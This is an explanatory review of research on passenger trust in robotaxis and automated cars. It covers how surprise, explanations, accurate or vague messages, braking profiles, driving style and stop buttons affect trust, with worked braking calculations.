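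Trust ratings are also a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Participants in an experiment usually take the next ride because the experiment includes one, whatever they thought of the last. The Dutch airline pilots, 59% of whom reported no change in trust after a surprise, likewise had to keep flying for work. But robotaxi passengers can usually travel another way. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove into a construction zone, said he had used the service only once since.

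Continued use is also an ambiguous sign of trust. A person may keep using a robotaxi because it is cheap or no other taxi is available, and may stop because of the price. The choice of trips could reveal more. Someone who still rides across town but avoids the freeway has lost trust in one of the car's abilities and kept it in others. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends judging trust repair by such later choices as well as by immediate reactions. It also notes that a forgotten preference and a failed manoeuvre affect different expectations.

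### When is losing trust the right response?

A passenger's trust can be better calibrated after it falls. Slade had good reason to lose trust in how the car handled construction zones, and a recall later confirmed that the fault affected the whole fleet.

A harmless surprise misleads passengers when they underestimate how often a sound car would do the same thing. In the first Bayes example, the passenger gave a sound car only a 0.005 probability of braking hard on an apparently empty road. But sound cars also brake for things that passengers can't see, such as an approaching ambulance. If the true probability is 0.05, suspicion should rise from 5% to about 10%, not 51%. The passenger reasoned well from a wrong estimate, which a true explanation could correct.

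*Trust in automated vehicles* cites distrust of a car that drives safely and legally as an example of poorly calibrated trust. This is right if trust means confidence in the car's safety, but a passenger who needs to catch a train may reasonably stop relying on a safe car that has twice waited half an hour at a junction.

People may also judge an automated car more harshly than a human driver. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), participants considered simulated accidents involving one or the other. In five of six scenarios, they blamed the automated vehicle more and trusted it less. Some of this harshness could be justified, because a software fault, unlike one driver's lapse, may exist in every car in the fleet. But by the same reasoning, passengers should also consider the fleet's good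 record, which contains far more evidence than their own few rides.

Regained trust can be as poor a guide to a vehicle's reliability as lost trust. Passengers in Jaguar Land Rover's pod regained their trust after a near collision and a complete loss of power, although nobody had told them that anything had been repaired. If the failure had been real, the pod would have failed on one ride in nine, an appalling rate for a taxi. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* describes a related risk, that a good conversation with the car after a failure could restore people's acceptance before the car drives any better. Free rides after a frightening incident could have the same effect.

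Even a run of good rides may prove little. If a fault appears on one ride in a hundred, a passenger has an 82% chance of 20 smooth rides in a row even if nobody has fixed it. The type of ride also matters. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a person has encountered, rather than by time or distance. Twenty smooth trips to the office are some evidence that the car can handle that route, but hardly any evidence that it will now stop for a row of cones on the freeway.

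## Does it help to tell passengers what the vehicle is doing and why?

Telling passengers what a vehicle is about to do and why can increase their trust, but the effect depends on when they hear the explanation and whether it is true. In one simulator study, explanations increased trust when they came seven seconds before the car acted, but not when they came just after. In other studies, wrong explanations made people less comfortable with a car even though it drove well, and extra detail did not make passengers more accepting of stops the car made by mistake.

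### Four kinds of message

A message can tell passengers what the vehicle will do, why it is doing it, what it has detected, or how certain the detection is. "Changing lanes" describes the action, and "changing lanes to let the ambulance pass" adds the reason. "Ambulance behind" describes only what the car has detected, so the passenger has to work out what the car will do. "Possible ambulance behind" adds that the detection is uncertain. The wristband in the Eindhoven study gave none of this information and only warned passengers that something was coming.

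Many messages mix the four kinds. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) used announcements such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." If a message like this helps, it is hard to tell whether the reason or the action made the difference. An earlier study by Koo and colleagues, which Du and colleagues summarise, separated actions from reasons for people who were still partly driving. Those who heard only the reason felt most positive about the car, while those who heard both drove most safely and those who heard only the action drove least safely. Passengers do no driving, so the finding that people liked hearing reasons is more relevant to them.

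Evidence on displaying the automation's uncertainty also comes largely from people who may have to take over. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, cite an experiment in which an animated heartbeat showed operators how uncertain the automation was and helped them calibrate their trust. The same display could help a driver get ready to steer but might only worry a passenger, who cannot take over.

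### Before, during or after

Du and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car for four drives of six to eight minutes. On each drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as slowing down, changing lanes or taking a new route. On one drive, it gave no explanation. On another, a recorded voice explained each action seven seconds before it happened, and on another, within one second after it. On the remaining drive, the car explained each proposed action and asked for permission.

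Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. Explanations given afterwards produced no more trust than no explanation. When the researchers averaged the two timings, explanations had no significant effect on trust.

Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Anxiety averaged only 2.6 out of 7, so there was little for an explanation to reduce. The measurements do not support the claim, made at one point in the paper's discussion, that early explanations lowered anxiety and workload.

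When the car asked permission, people gave it lower trust ratings and considered it less intelligent than when it simply explained and acted, but they ranked the two drives about equally when ordering all four by trust. The car asked, for example, whether to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle, and a passenger might well wonder why a competent car needed to ask that.

The drives also had different road events, which may explain some of the difference in trust. The car met an oversized vehicle and an approaching police car on the drive with early explanations, and a truck that stopped abruptly on the drive with late ones. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so it could give that much warning of a planned lane change but not of an emergency stop for a child.

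Explanations that come too late to prepare passengers may still have some value. In *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, Schneider (2025) showed 40 people a recorded automated ride. Half saw live explanations as text, lights and labels drawn over the road. Afterwards, everyone could use a phone app that explained what had happened.

Of the 20 people without live explanations, 13 said that some of the car's reactions were unclear, compared with 7 of the 20 who had them. Live explanations also raised the average rating for feeling in control from 2.7 to 3.7, although passengers could not control the car. Using the app after the ride raised the ratings further, to 3.4 in the group without live explanations and 4.2 in the other. Since the question was about feeling in control during the ride, the app must have changed how people looked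 back on it, or how they answered the question the second time.

The app was most useful to people who had received no explanation earlier. In that group, 14 of 20 found it helpful, compared with 6 of 20 who had received live explanations. Neither kind of explanation made people feel significantly safer, probably because they already felt safe watching a video.

An explanation can also come long before the event. In the motorway study by Kraus and colleagues, people who had learned in advance why the car might stop lost hardly any trust when it did.

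### The planned path on a robotaxi's screen

Some robotaxis continuously show their planned path and the vehicles, people and traffic lights they have detected. Xie, Wang and He, in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, tested such a display in a commercial service in Guangzhou with no driver on board. Sixteen first-time riders, all fairly prone to motion sickness, took the same 15 km route twice, at least three days apart, once with the display visible and once with it covered.

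The display had no significant effect on trust, on how predictable people found the car, or on sickness. Trust rose by about half a point out of 7 during the first ride and then levelled off. The sickness score typically rose by 2.1 points with the display and 6.9 without it, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance among 16 people.

Xie and colleagues suggest that, as far as trust is concerned, operators could treat showing the planned path as optional. That is a strong conclusion from a study that could reliably detect only large effects. The riders also had good reason to ignore the path. They were watching documentaries on the same screen, their payment depended partly on answering questions about them, and an experimenter reminded them to watch if their attention wandered. The path appeared at the edge of the screen, with no explanation of the vehicle's actions.

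This is still a fair test of one common situation, in which a passenger is absorbed in something else and the information appears unobtrusively in a corner. We can learn little from it about a passenger who looks up after a jolt and wants to know what happened. In an earlier hidden-driver study by Oliveira and colleagues, which Xie and colleagues cite, showing the intended path and hazards did increase trust.

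### Why more information does not suit everyone

Hartwich and colleagues (2021) compared two displays in *Improving Passenger Experience and Trust in Automated Vehicles Through User-Adaptive HMIs* (HMI stands for human-machine interface). Fifty first-time users rode in a simulated automated car. One display showed driving information all the time, and the other showed it only when the situation called for it. Passengers trusted the car more and had a better experience with either display than with none.

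The best display depended on how much people had trusted automated cars beforehand. Those with more trust felt safest and most comfortable with the selective display, while those with less trust tended to do better with the permanent one. A doubtful passenger may want repeated evidence that the car has noticed a cyclist, while a confident one may find it distracting. If so, a display that reassures a passenger at first might annoy them after a few good rides.

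Other studies also give some reason to limit what passengers are told. Participants in a study by Flohr and colleagues, which Schneider discusses, preferred information that appeared when it was relevant. Some of the people Omeiza and colleagues tested found detailed spoken messages repetitive. The form of the message also matters, since vibrations reduced people's understanding of the car in Schneider's first experiment.

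### Why people like to hear a purpose

An explanation of why a car stopped can give a cause ("The car stopped because there were pedestrians") or a purpose ("The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross"). Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested which kind of explanation people prefer.

In one study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and explained what a blue car did. Separate questions covered why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the answers.

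People rated an explanation more highly the more it seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions. Such references predicted the ratings better than references to other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. It made no difference whether the people who wrote the explanations had been told that the car drove itself, so people seem quite willing to describe a machine in terms of goals.

Gyevnar and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people understand complex systems by treating them as agents with goals. Explaining the car's goal is useful because the goal still applies when circumstances change. A passenger who learns that the car stops to keep pedestrians safe can predict what it will do at the next crossing, even if the pedestrian there is on the other side of the road.

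The preference is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Explanations that answered the question about goals scored no better than those about influences, although both scored slightly better than explanations of what might have been different. Nearly three quarters of the explanations mixed at least two types. Longer explanations also tended to score higher, so people may have partly liked the effort put into them.

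The ratings show which explanations sounded good to people who were judging text and animations and had not been surprised in a moving car. The "trust" rating was unusual because raters were asked whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car and when not to. The writers had inferred the explanations from the animation, so nobody could check them against the actual reasons for a real car's behavior.

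### Good driving and wrong words

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong explanations when an automated car drives correctly. They showed 232 people online videos of a simulated car, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Each scene had three versions, in which the driving was identical, safe and lawful, and only the explanation differed. People could hear the explanation and read it on the dashboard.

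For example, when the car braked because a pedestrian was crossing, the accurate message gave that action and reason. Another version gave the wrong reason, that the car was braking for a cyclist. The worst version got both the action and the reason wrong, describing the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average rating or choice | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
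| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People's confidence in the driving fell by nearly half between the accurate and the worst version of the car's announcements, although the driving was the same. It fell further when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash.

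This reaction is reasonable if the messages and the driving depend on the same software, because a car that announces a non-existent cyclist may soon brake for one. If separate software produces the messages, a wrong message is much weaker evidence about the driving, but a passenger can't tell which design the car uses.

The study probably exaggerates how often people would notice such mistakes. Participants saw all three versions of each scene and had nothing to do but watch and rate, and two thirds of the explanations were wrong. Every version included an explanation, so the results show the harm from errors but not the benefit of accurate messages. "Comfort" here meant comfort in relying on the car, which is closer to trust than to a pleasant ride. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly over the session, but by the end they felt they understood the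 vehicles' decisions less well.

Omeiza and colleagues asked whether vague messages would be better. If a car mistakes a bus for a van, announcing "van ahead" could reveal the mistake, but "vehicle ahead" would still be correct. In virtual reality, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each with spoken messages. The car's detection errors never affected its driving.

| Messages | Noticeably wrong | Felt safe (1 to 7) | Felt anxious (1 to 7) | Felt like taking over (1 to 7) |
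|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, mostly right | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, half wrong | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People felt just as safe with specific messages that were mostly right as with vague ones, although the researchers had expected the vague messages to make them feel safer. Some disliked the vagueness, especially when the car called a traffic light a "traffic sign" and didn't mention its colour.

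People felt less safe and more anxious when half of the specific messages were wrong than when nearly all were right. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. The messages had led the passenger to supervise the car, a task that automation was supposed to remove.

With vague messages, people were significantly less anxious and less inclined to take over than with specific, half-wrong ones. The difference in feeling safe, about one point, was not statistically significant. The vague messages would have sounded the same however badly the car identified other road users, so vague wording may be able to keep passengers calm in a car with a serious fault.

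### Explaining a mistaken stop

Schneider's fourth experiment, in 2021, also included driving mistakes. The 113 online participants watched a five-minute ride with three ordinary events and three mistaken stops. The car waited 10 seconds for a pedestrian who did not intend to cross, stopped for 12 seconds behind parked cars as if they were a traffic jam, and obeyed a stop sign on an advertising poster.

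At each event, the car sent a short chat message, such as "I have spotted a stop sign." Sixty-nine people could also ask for more detail, which came as a picture with the relevant object highlighted and, for some events, a longer explanation. The other 44 received only the short message.

People wanted to take over after 72% of the mistaken stops, compared with 22% of the ordinary events. The option of more detail barely changed the figure for mistaken stops, which was 71% with the option and 73% without it. The option didn't repair the experience of the ride either. It did make people feel somewhat more in control, but this effect was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

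A picture that labels parked cars as a traffic jam is unlikely to reassure a passenger who can see that they are parked. The explanation accurately reflected the car's mistaken interpretation of the scene. Schneider calls this an information dilemma, because messages that help on ordinary rides can also draw attention to a failure.

The experiment had no group without messages, so it cannot show whether the short messages helped. Another eight people took the ride on a real road with a hidden driver, but they were too few for a statistical comparison. Three of them said they would have preferred to take over.

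Schneider suggests that requests for information could help a company detect failures, since passengers made them after 46% of mistaken stops and 26% of ordinary events. This would work less well in a real service, where mistakes are presumably much rarer. If one event in 20 were a mistake and passengers behaved as they did in the study, only about 9% of requests would follow a mistake. Many requests from different passengers at the same place would be a better sign of a failure.

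### One stop, four messages

Suppose a robotaxi stops on a quiet street. Its sensors have detected what may be a person behind a parked van, but the passenger, who was reading, looks up and sees only the van and an empty road. This resembles several situations in Wiegand and colleagues' catalogue, and the car could explain the stop in four ways.

| Kind of message | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
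|---|---|---|---|
| What it will do | "Stopping here for a moment." | Can prepare the passenger if it comes early enough | Leaves the stop unexplained |
| Why | "Waiting in case someone steps out from behind the van." | Gives a purpose | Sounds sensible even if nobody is there |
| What it perceives | "Pedestrian behind the van." | Specific, and the passenger may be able to check it | A visible mistake can reduce confidence in the driving |
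| How sure it is | "Possible pedestrian. Still checking." | Admits that the car could be wrong | May worry a passenger who can do nothing about it |

The message about the action is the least useful here, because by the time the passenger looks up, they already know that the car has stopped. Du and colleagues found a benefit from early announcements, but those included reasons and came seven seconds ahead, which was more notice than this car could give.

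Participants in Omeiza and colleagues' study felt safe with specific messages that were nearly always right. But if a car gives the message "Pedestrian behind the van" when it is unsure, and the pedestrian turns out to be a rubbish bin, Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that the passenger may start to doubt the car's driving as well as its messages. A true message can also be useless. One robotaxi passenger in China sat for ten or twenty minutes with a message that there was a car ahead.

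The message about certainty is more honest, but it has the weakest evidence because its supporting studies involved people who could intervene. "Still checking" might reassure some passengers that the car is being careful but make others think it is confused.

The message that gives the reason has the best support. It states a purpose, which people tend to find satisfying, and it explains why stopping on a road that looks empty could be sensible. The words "in case" also convey some uncertainty without a separate warning.

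If nobody appears, the car could add, "Nobody there. Driving on." This would correct its earlier message, and a passenger might learn that some stops are false alarms. It might also reduce their trust, perhaps rightly if false alarms were frequent. None of the experiments described here tested this suggestion.

### When a plausible explanation hides a fault

A convincing explanation can make passengers trust a car that has just made a mistake. The risk is greatest when they cannot check the explanation, because they were reading or the supposed cause is out of sight. The passenger behind the van, for example, could not tell whether there was a pedestrian, whereas Schneider's participants could see that the parked cars were not a traffic jam.

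In the earlier example using Bayes' rule, one hard stop on an empty road raised a passenger's suspicion of a fault from 5% to 51%. Suppose the car then gives a plausible reason for stopping. If a working car would do this 95% of the time and a faulty one 90% of the time, the explanation is very weak evidence, and suspicion should fall only to 50%. But if the passenger assumes that a faulty car would give a plausible reason just 10% of the time, their suspicion falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, but the error is easy to make because people often expect a confused person to sound confused, whereas software that has misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian can still describe the pedestrian clearly.

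Some research suggests that people trust explanations more than they should. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. Omeiza and colleagues cite evidence that placebo explanations, which contain no real information, can have effects as positive as those of genuine ones. One participant in their own study thought the car with vague messages understood its surroundings better, because its announcements were correct.

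A company that judged its messages only by passengers' trust would have an incentive to make them vague and reassuring. A better test would compare trust after justified stops with trust after mistaken ones, when passengers can't see the cause of either. If average trust without a message were 5 out of 7 after a justified stop and 4 after a mistaken one, a message that raised both to 6 would succeed by the company's measure. But passengers would be worse at telling justified stops from mistaken ones.

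## Can driving style and passenger controls reduce surprise?

Driving style can probably prevent some surprises, because a vehicle that brakes early and gently gives passengers time to see why it is slowing. On test tracks, passengers preferred braking to be gentle or moderate but accepted harder braking when a pedestrian appeared suddenly. Robotaxis let passengers request a stop or call a support worker, but there is only weak evidence that these options make people less uneasy.

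### How braking announces a stop

Deceleration is the rate at which a vehicle loses speed, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). A car that brakes at 1 m/s² loses 3.6 km/h every second. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, measured in m/s³. Steady braking involves no jerk, even when it is hard. Passengers feel jerk when the car starts or stops braking.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has to stop at a red light. Its braking builds up evenly to a peak, stays there, and fades as gradually as it began. Three formulas then describe the stop:

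jerk = peak deceleration ÷ build-up time

duration = speed ÷ peak deceleration + build-up time

distance = ½ × speed × duration

| | Early stop | Late stop |
|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Build-up time | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Jerk | 0.5 m/s³ | 7 m/s³ |
| Duration | 15.9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Distance | 110 metres | 31 metres |

A passenger watching the road learns much more from the early stop. The late car passes the 110-metre point at full speed and does not begin braking for nearly six more seconds. When the late car brakes, 31 metres from the line, the early car would already have slowed to 28 km/h. The passenger in the late car may spend those seconds wondering whether it has detected the red light.

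When the car brakes early, a passenger who is reading can still feel the stop begin. The car loses less than 4 km/h in the first two seconds, and the passenger then has almost 14 seconds to look up and find the reason. A car that brakes late loses 22 km/h in the first two seconds and stops 2.5 seconds after that.

*Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) gives limits of 1 m/s³ for comfortable jerk and 2 m/s³ for acceptable jerk. The jerk in the early stop is well below both limits, while the jerk in the late stop is more than three times the higher limit.

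### Braking like a chauffeur

Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, compared three ways of slowing down on a German test track. They based two on a professional chauffeur, who typically released the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds, and then braked gradually. The third, called One-Step, resembled the braking of current driver-assistance systems.

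| Profile | Easing off | Main braking |
|---|---|---|
| One-Step | None | 1.0 m/s², with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³ |
| Two-Step V1 | 0.5 m/s² for 2 seconds, with a jerk of 1.0 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s², with a jerk of 0.3 m/s³ |
| Two-Step V2 | 0.5 m/s² for 2 seconds, with a jerk of 1.0 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s², with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³ |

Thirty-six people sat in the driver's seat of an automated Volkswagen while it slowed for two bends, a speed limit sign and a stop sign. They experienced each of three deceleration profiles twice, once while watching the road and once while playing a game on a phone. On average, they rated all three profiles above 6 out of 7 for comfort, with no significant difference between them.

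People ranked Two-Step V1 first more often than the other profiles. It ranked significantly higher than V2 but not significantly higher than One-Step. In interviews, people called V1 calm, while some found V2 jerky or risky. Horn and colleagues attribute the preference for V1 partly to its lower jerk, but its jerk was lower only during the main braking and was initially higher than One-Step's.

The phone game made no significant difference to comfort. Half of the 34 people in the analysis said the game distracted them and they were barely aware of the car's movements. Eleven could not tell at least two of the profiles apart. Gentle braking may therefore pass unnoticed, which avoids a jolt but gives a distracted passenger little warning. Horn and colleagues cite research by Müller and colleagues in which the smallest difference in jerk that people noticed averaged 0.53 m/s³, about the same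 as the jerk in the early stop above.

These passengers had little reason to be surprised because they had practised on the same track, the dashboard announced upcoming manoeuvres, and there was no other traffic. The study shows that several kinds of gentle braking are comfortable when people know what is coming, but it does not show which kind best prepares people who don't know.

Braking can also begin too early. In an earlier test-track study by Scherer and colleagues, people thought a braking profile based on human driving began to slow the car too soon. They preferred a firmer stop, even though its peak deceleration was 1.35 m/s², compared with 0.81 m/s² for the human-based profile. Even gentle braking may seem odd to a passenger who sees no need to slow down yet.

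### When a pedestrian appears

How hard an automated car should brake also depends on what passengers can see. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) had 41 people ride around a test track in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². From 50 km/h, steady braking at these rates would stop a car in about 64, 39 and 28 metres.

People generally preferred braking rates of 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². At crosswalks, the researchers varied how long an approaching pedestrian was visible, and people accepted 3.5 m/s² when the pedestrian appeared more unexpectedly. At intersections with a blocked view, the braking rate affected comfort more than the presence of an approaching vehicle did, and people again preferred the two lower rates.

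One possible explanation is that a pedestrian who appears late makes hard braking necessary, whereas a careful driver would slow down for a blind intersection whether or not another vehicle was coming. Passengers may accept hard braking for a visible reason only if the car could not have braked earlier. A passenger who had seen the pedestrian ten seconds before might reasonably ask why the car did not brake sooner.

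Passengers can also accept a hard stop they didn't expect. The pedestrian may have startled people who then judged the braking to be right. Comfort ratings alone can't distinguish that reaction from no surprise at all.

### Driving like a person or like a machine

Making cars drive like people might prevent surprise, since passengers often judge a car by what they would have done themselves. Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Driving Style*, using a warehouse in Coventry, England, laid out like a pedestrianised town centre. Two small driverless pods drove around it at once, each carrying one passenger. Partitions two metres high often hid the pods from each other at junctions.

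For 22 people, the pods drove like a cautious human, slowing at every junction and creeping forward as if to look round the corner. For another 21, the pods drove as if the other pod's position were already known, either going through a junction without slowing or stopping for a pod that the passenger could not yet see. Both groups took four rides of about four minutes and rated their trust after each, on a scale from 12 to 84.

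| Ride | Human-like driving | Machine-like driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 | 63.2 |
| 2 | 59.6 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 69.4 |

Trust rose significantly over the four rides, but the difference between the styles was not significant. The study had only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it measured, so one style may still be better. The two groups also took part about a week apart, and most participants were men who worked for a car manufacturer.

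The interviews suggest that passengers do not always expect human-like driving and can be surprised by it. One person found the pod's creeping, a human habit, "a bit unexpected" because they had thought a pod would drive less naturally than a human. Another said that a pod with sensors all round should detect at once whether the way was clear.

Others were uneasy when the pod drove like a machine. One wondered why it had not stopped to check a corner, and thought this would feel unsafe on a real road. Another did not understand how it could stop for a pod that was still out of sight. The other pod soon drove past, which explained the stop, but a robotaxi passenger may never see why the car stopped.

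Passengers' expectations therefore depend on what they think the vehicle can detect. Human-like driving suits passengers who imagine the vehicle as a careful driver, but may puzzle those who imagine it as part of a network of vehicles that share information. Trust rose with either style, so repeated rides without trouble may matter more than which style the vehicle uses. The study did not test a style that kept changing, so it could not measure how much consistency contributed to trust.

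### Should passengers choose the style?

Oliveira and colleagues suggest that vehicles should start with a cautious, human-like style and become more assertive as passengers gain experience, perhaps at a pace the passengers set. Horn and colleagues also see a possible benefit in customised styles. They found no link between people's preferences and their age, gender, interest in cars or susceptibility to motion sickness. If that is generally true, companies would have to ask customers which style they prefer rather than guess from their profiles.

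A company could define driving styles as limits on acceleration and jerk. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler et al. (2026) describe three sets of limits for automated driving, which they call, from strictest to loosest, "public transport", "normal" and "aggressive". The driving profiles allow stronger braking than forward acceleration because people tolerate braking better. Rothenhäusler et al. also judge comfort by the vehicle's actual motion, which can differ from what the software commands.

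Letting passengers choose a driving style could reduce surprise even if the driving were no smoother. A passenger who selects a brisk ride has some reason to expect quick lane changes. Saving the choice for later rides might also work, because when Beggiato and colleagues tested people twice, a year apart, the same people tended to be the most uncomfortable. But first-time riders may not know which style they want, and two people sharing a car may prefer different styles.

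A car could instead adjust its driving when a passenger seems uncomfortable. This is harder, because faces and heart rates are unreliable signs of discomfort and rarely show its cause. If a passenger were upset by bad news on the phone, the car might start driving more slowly, and the passenger wouldn't know why.

Offering a gentler ride that the passenger can accept or decline would be safer and would prevent unexplained changes. However, frequent offers would be annoying, and passengers might wonder why the car classified them as nervous.

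### What passengers can ask a robotaxi to do

According to operators' instructions, passengers can influence where a robotaxi goes but can't drive it. Waymo's *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" option, in the app and on the car's screen, that makes the car look for a safe place to stop. Passengers can cancel the request. They may use the screens, seats and windows, but no other controls.

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) covers a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) covers a four-seat vehicle whose passengers face each other.

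| Service | How to request a stop | How to reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | Support button on the screen, or a call from the app |
| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or a physical Stop button for emergencies | Support button on the screen, or by phone |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the screen, or by asking a support worker | Help button on the screen, an emergency call button overhead, or by phone |

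Cybercab passengers can change their destination in the app. Waymo passengers can do the same or add stops, according to a company statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. The article describes nearly all of the passengers' tools as indirect. Waymo's support workers are available at any hour, according to Waymo's *Contact Support*.

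A passenger who presses a stop button may have to wait for the vehicle to stop. The Cybercab's Stop button requests an immediate pullover, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support, but the car still has to find a safe place at the side of the road, which may take longer on a highway. At Zoox, a support worker contacts the passengers to confirm the request, and the vehicle may not pull over immediately.

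The delay makes sense, because a car that stopped suddenly in a fast lane could be hit from behind. But a frightened passenger who presses "Stop" and feels the car keep driving may well be surprised again, this time because an expected action didn't happen. A message such as "Stopping after the bridge, in about 40 seconds" would tell them that the request had worked.

The Tesla guide also describes a more direct way to stop the car, for when a passenger is in imminent danger or the car does not stop after a request. Pulling the door lever fully upwards releases the door and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at high speed it may pull over instead. The guide warns that doing this without an immediate danger could cause injury or death. A passenger who panics at a puzzling manoeuvre and pulls the lever could therefore face more danger than the manoeuvre posed.

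Operators also discourage casual use of some controls. MOIA, a German ride-sharing company, runs test rides with safety drivers on board. According to MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, passengers have a support button and a red SOS/Stop button above the seat, and the company may exclude people who misuse either. This policy protects staff from needless calls but could make an uneasy passenger hesitate to ask why the car has stopped.

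Support workers can help only if they know what is happening and can do something about it. They could do little for the man whose Waymo drove in circles. A support call may still help with a harmless surprise, for example if the worker can explain that the car is waiting for a blocked junction to clear.

### Does a button help if nobody presses it?

People may feel calmer when they know they could stop the car. The closest evidence is *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), an online study of 206 people. Participants imagined sitting in the driver's seat in two scenarios. In one, another car merged dangerously on a highway. In the other, their car slowed to 20 km/h on an apparently empty street, and then a school came into view.

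One participant trusted the car but wrote, "I would be happier that I can take over if necessary." This supports the idea that an option can reassure people even if they never use it. But only 14 people left such comments, nobody was in a moving car, and they were thinking about taking the wheel, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

The study's preliminary results suggest that people want control in particular situations. Participants who trusted the car more in one scenario tended to trust it more in the other, with a correlation of 0.58. But the share of the driving they left to the car in one scenario had a correlation of about zero with the share they left to it in the other. A passenger might therefore ignore the stop button on most rides but care a great deal about it on one.

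Studies with real stop buttons are not much more informative on this point. Nobody pressed the button in Stephenson and colleagues' pod, but the study had no comparison group without a button, so we cannot tell whether the button reassured anyone.

Giving passengers more influence does not always reassure them, as Du and colleagues found when their simulated car asked passengers for permission. An optional button differs from a compulsory question because passengers can forget about the button until they need it.

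To test this directly, researchers could give half the passengers a working stop button, tell the other half they have none, and take everyone on the same ride with a safety operator watching remotely. They should compare the full groups, including anyone who pressed the button. Excluding those people would remove some of the most anxious passengers from only one group, making the button look more calming than it was.

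### When the car has to brake hard

A car must sometimes brake harder than its passengers find comfortable. Suppose a person steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Ignoring the time needed to detect the person and apply the brakes, the car must brake at 3.9 m/s² to stop in time. If it never braked harder than 2.5 m/s², the upper end of what Carlowitz's passengers preferred, it would still be travelling at 30 km/h when it reached the person.

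Comfort can therefore guide the choice only among actions that are safe enough. The car can reduce the need for hard braking by driving more slowly where its view is blocked. At 30 km/h, it could stop in the same 25 metres by braking gently, at 1.4 m/s². But this would add about five seconds to every 100 metres. It would also cause more mild surprises while avoiding a few severe ones, because slowing down past parked vehicles is one of the puzzling situations in Wiegand and colleagues' catalogue.

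A similar choice arises when the sensors detect something that may be a person. Suppose it is 60 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at once would require a deceleration of only 1.6 m/s² to stop in time, but would slow the car for every false alarm. If the car kept its speed for two seconds while the software checked, it would then have to brake at 3.0 m/s².

As a compromise, the car could ease off first, like the chauffeur. If it slowed at 0.5 m/s² during the two seconds of checking, it would need to brake at only 2.5 m/s² afterwards. If the detection proved false, the car would have lost less than 4 km/h, which a passenger might not notice. Horn and colleagues did not test their two-step braking for this purpose, and the calculation ignores the time braking takes to build up.

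Some hard stops will still come without warning. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Waymo's design lead, Ryan Powell, says the company uses sound sparingly, for example when the car brakes suddenly for something the passenger can't see. An on-screen message always accompanies the sound, so the passenger can look up and read the reason.

The car's safety equipment can also surprise passengers. When a Zoox vehicle acts to avoid a crash, its seat belts may tighten and stay tight for up to 20 seconds. The manual explains this, but a passenger who has not read it may think the danger is still there after the car has avoided it.
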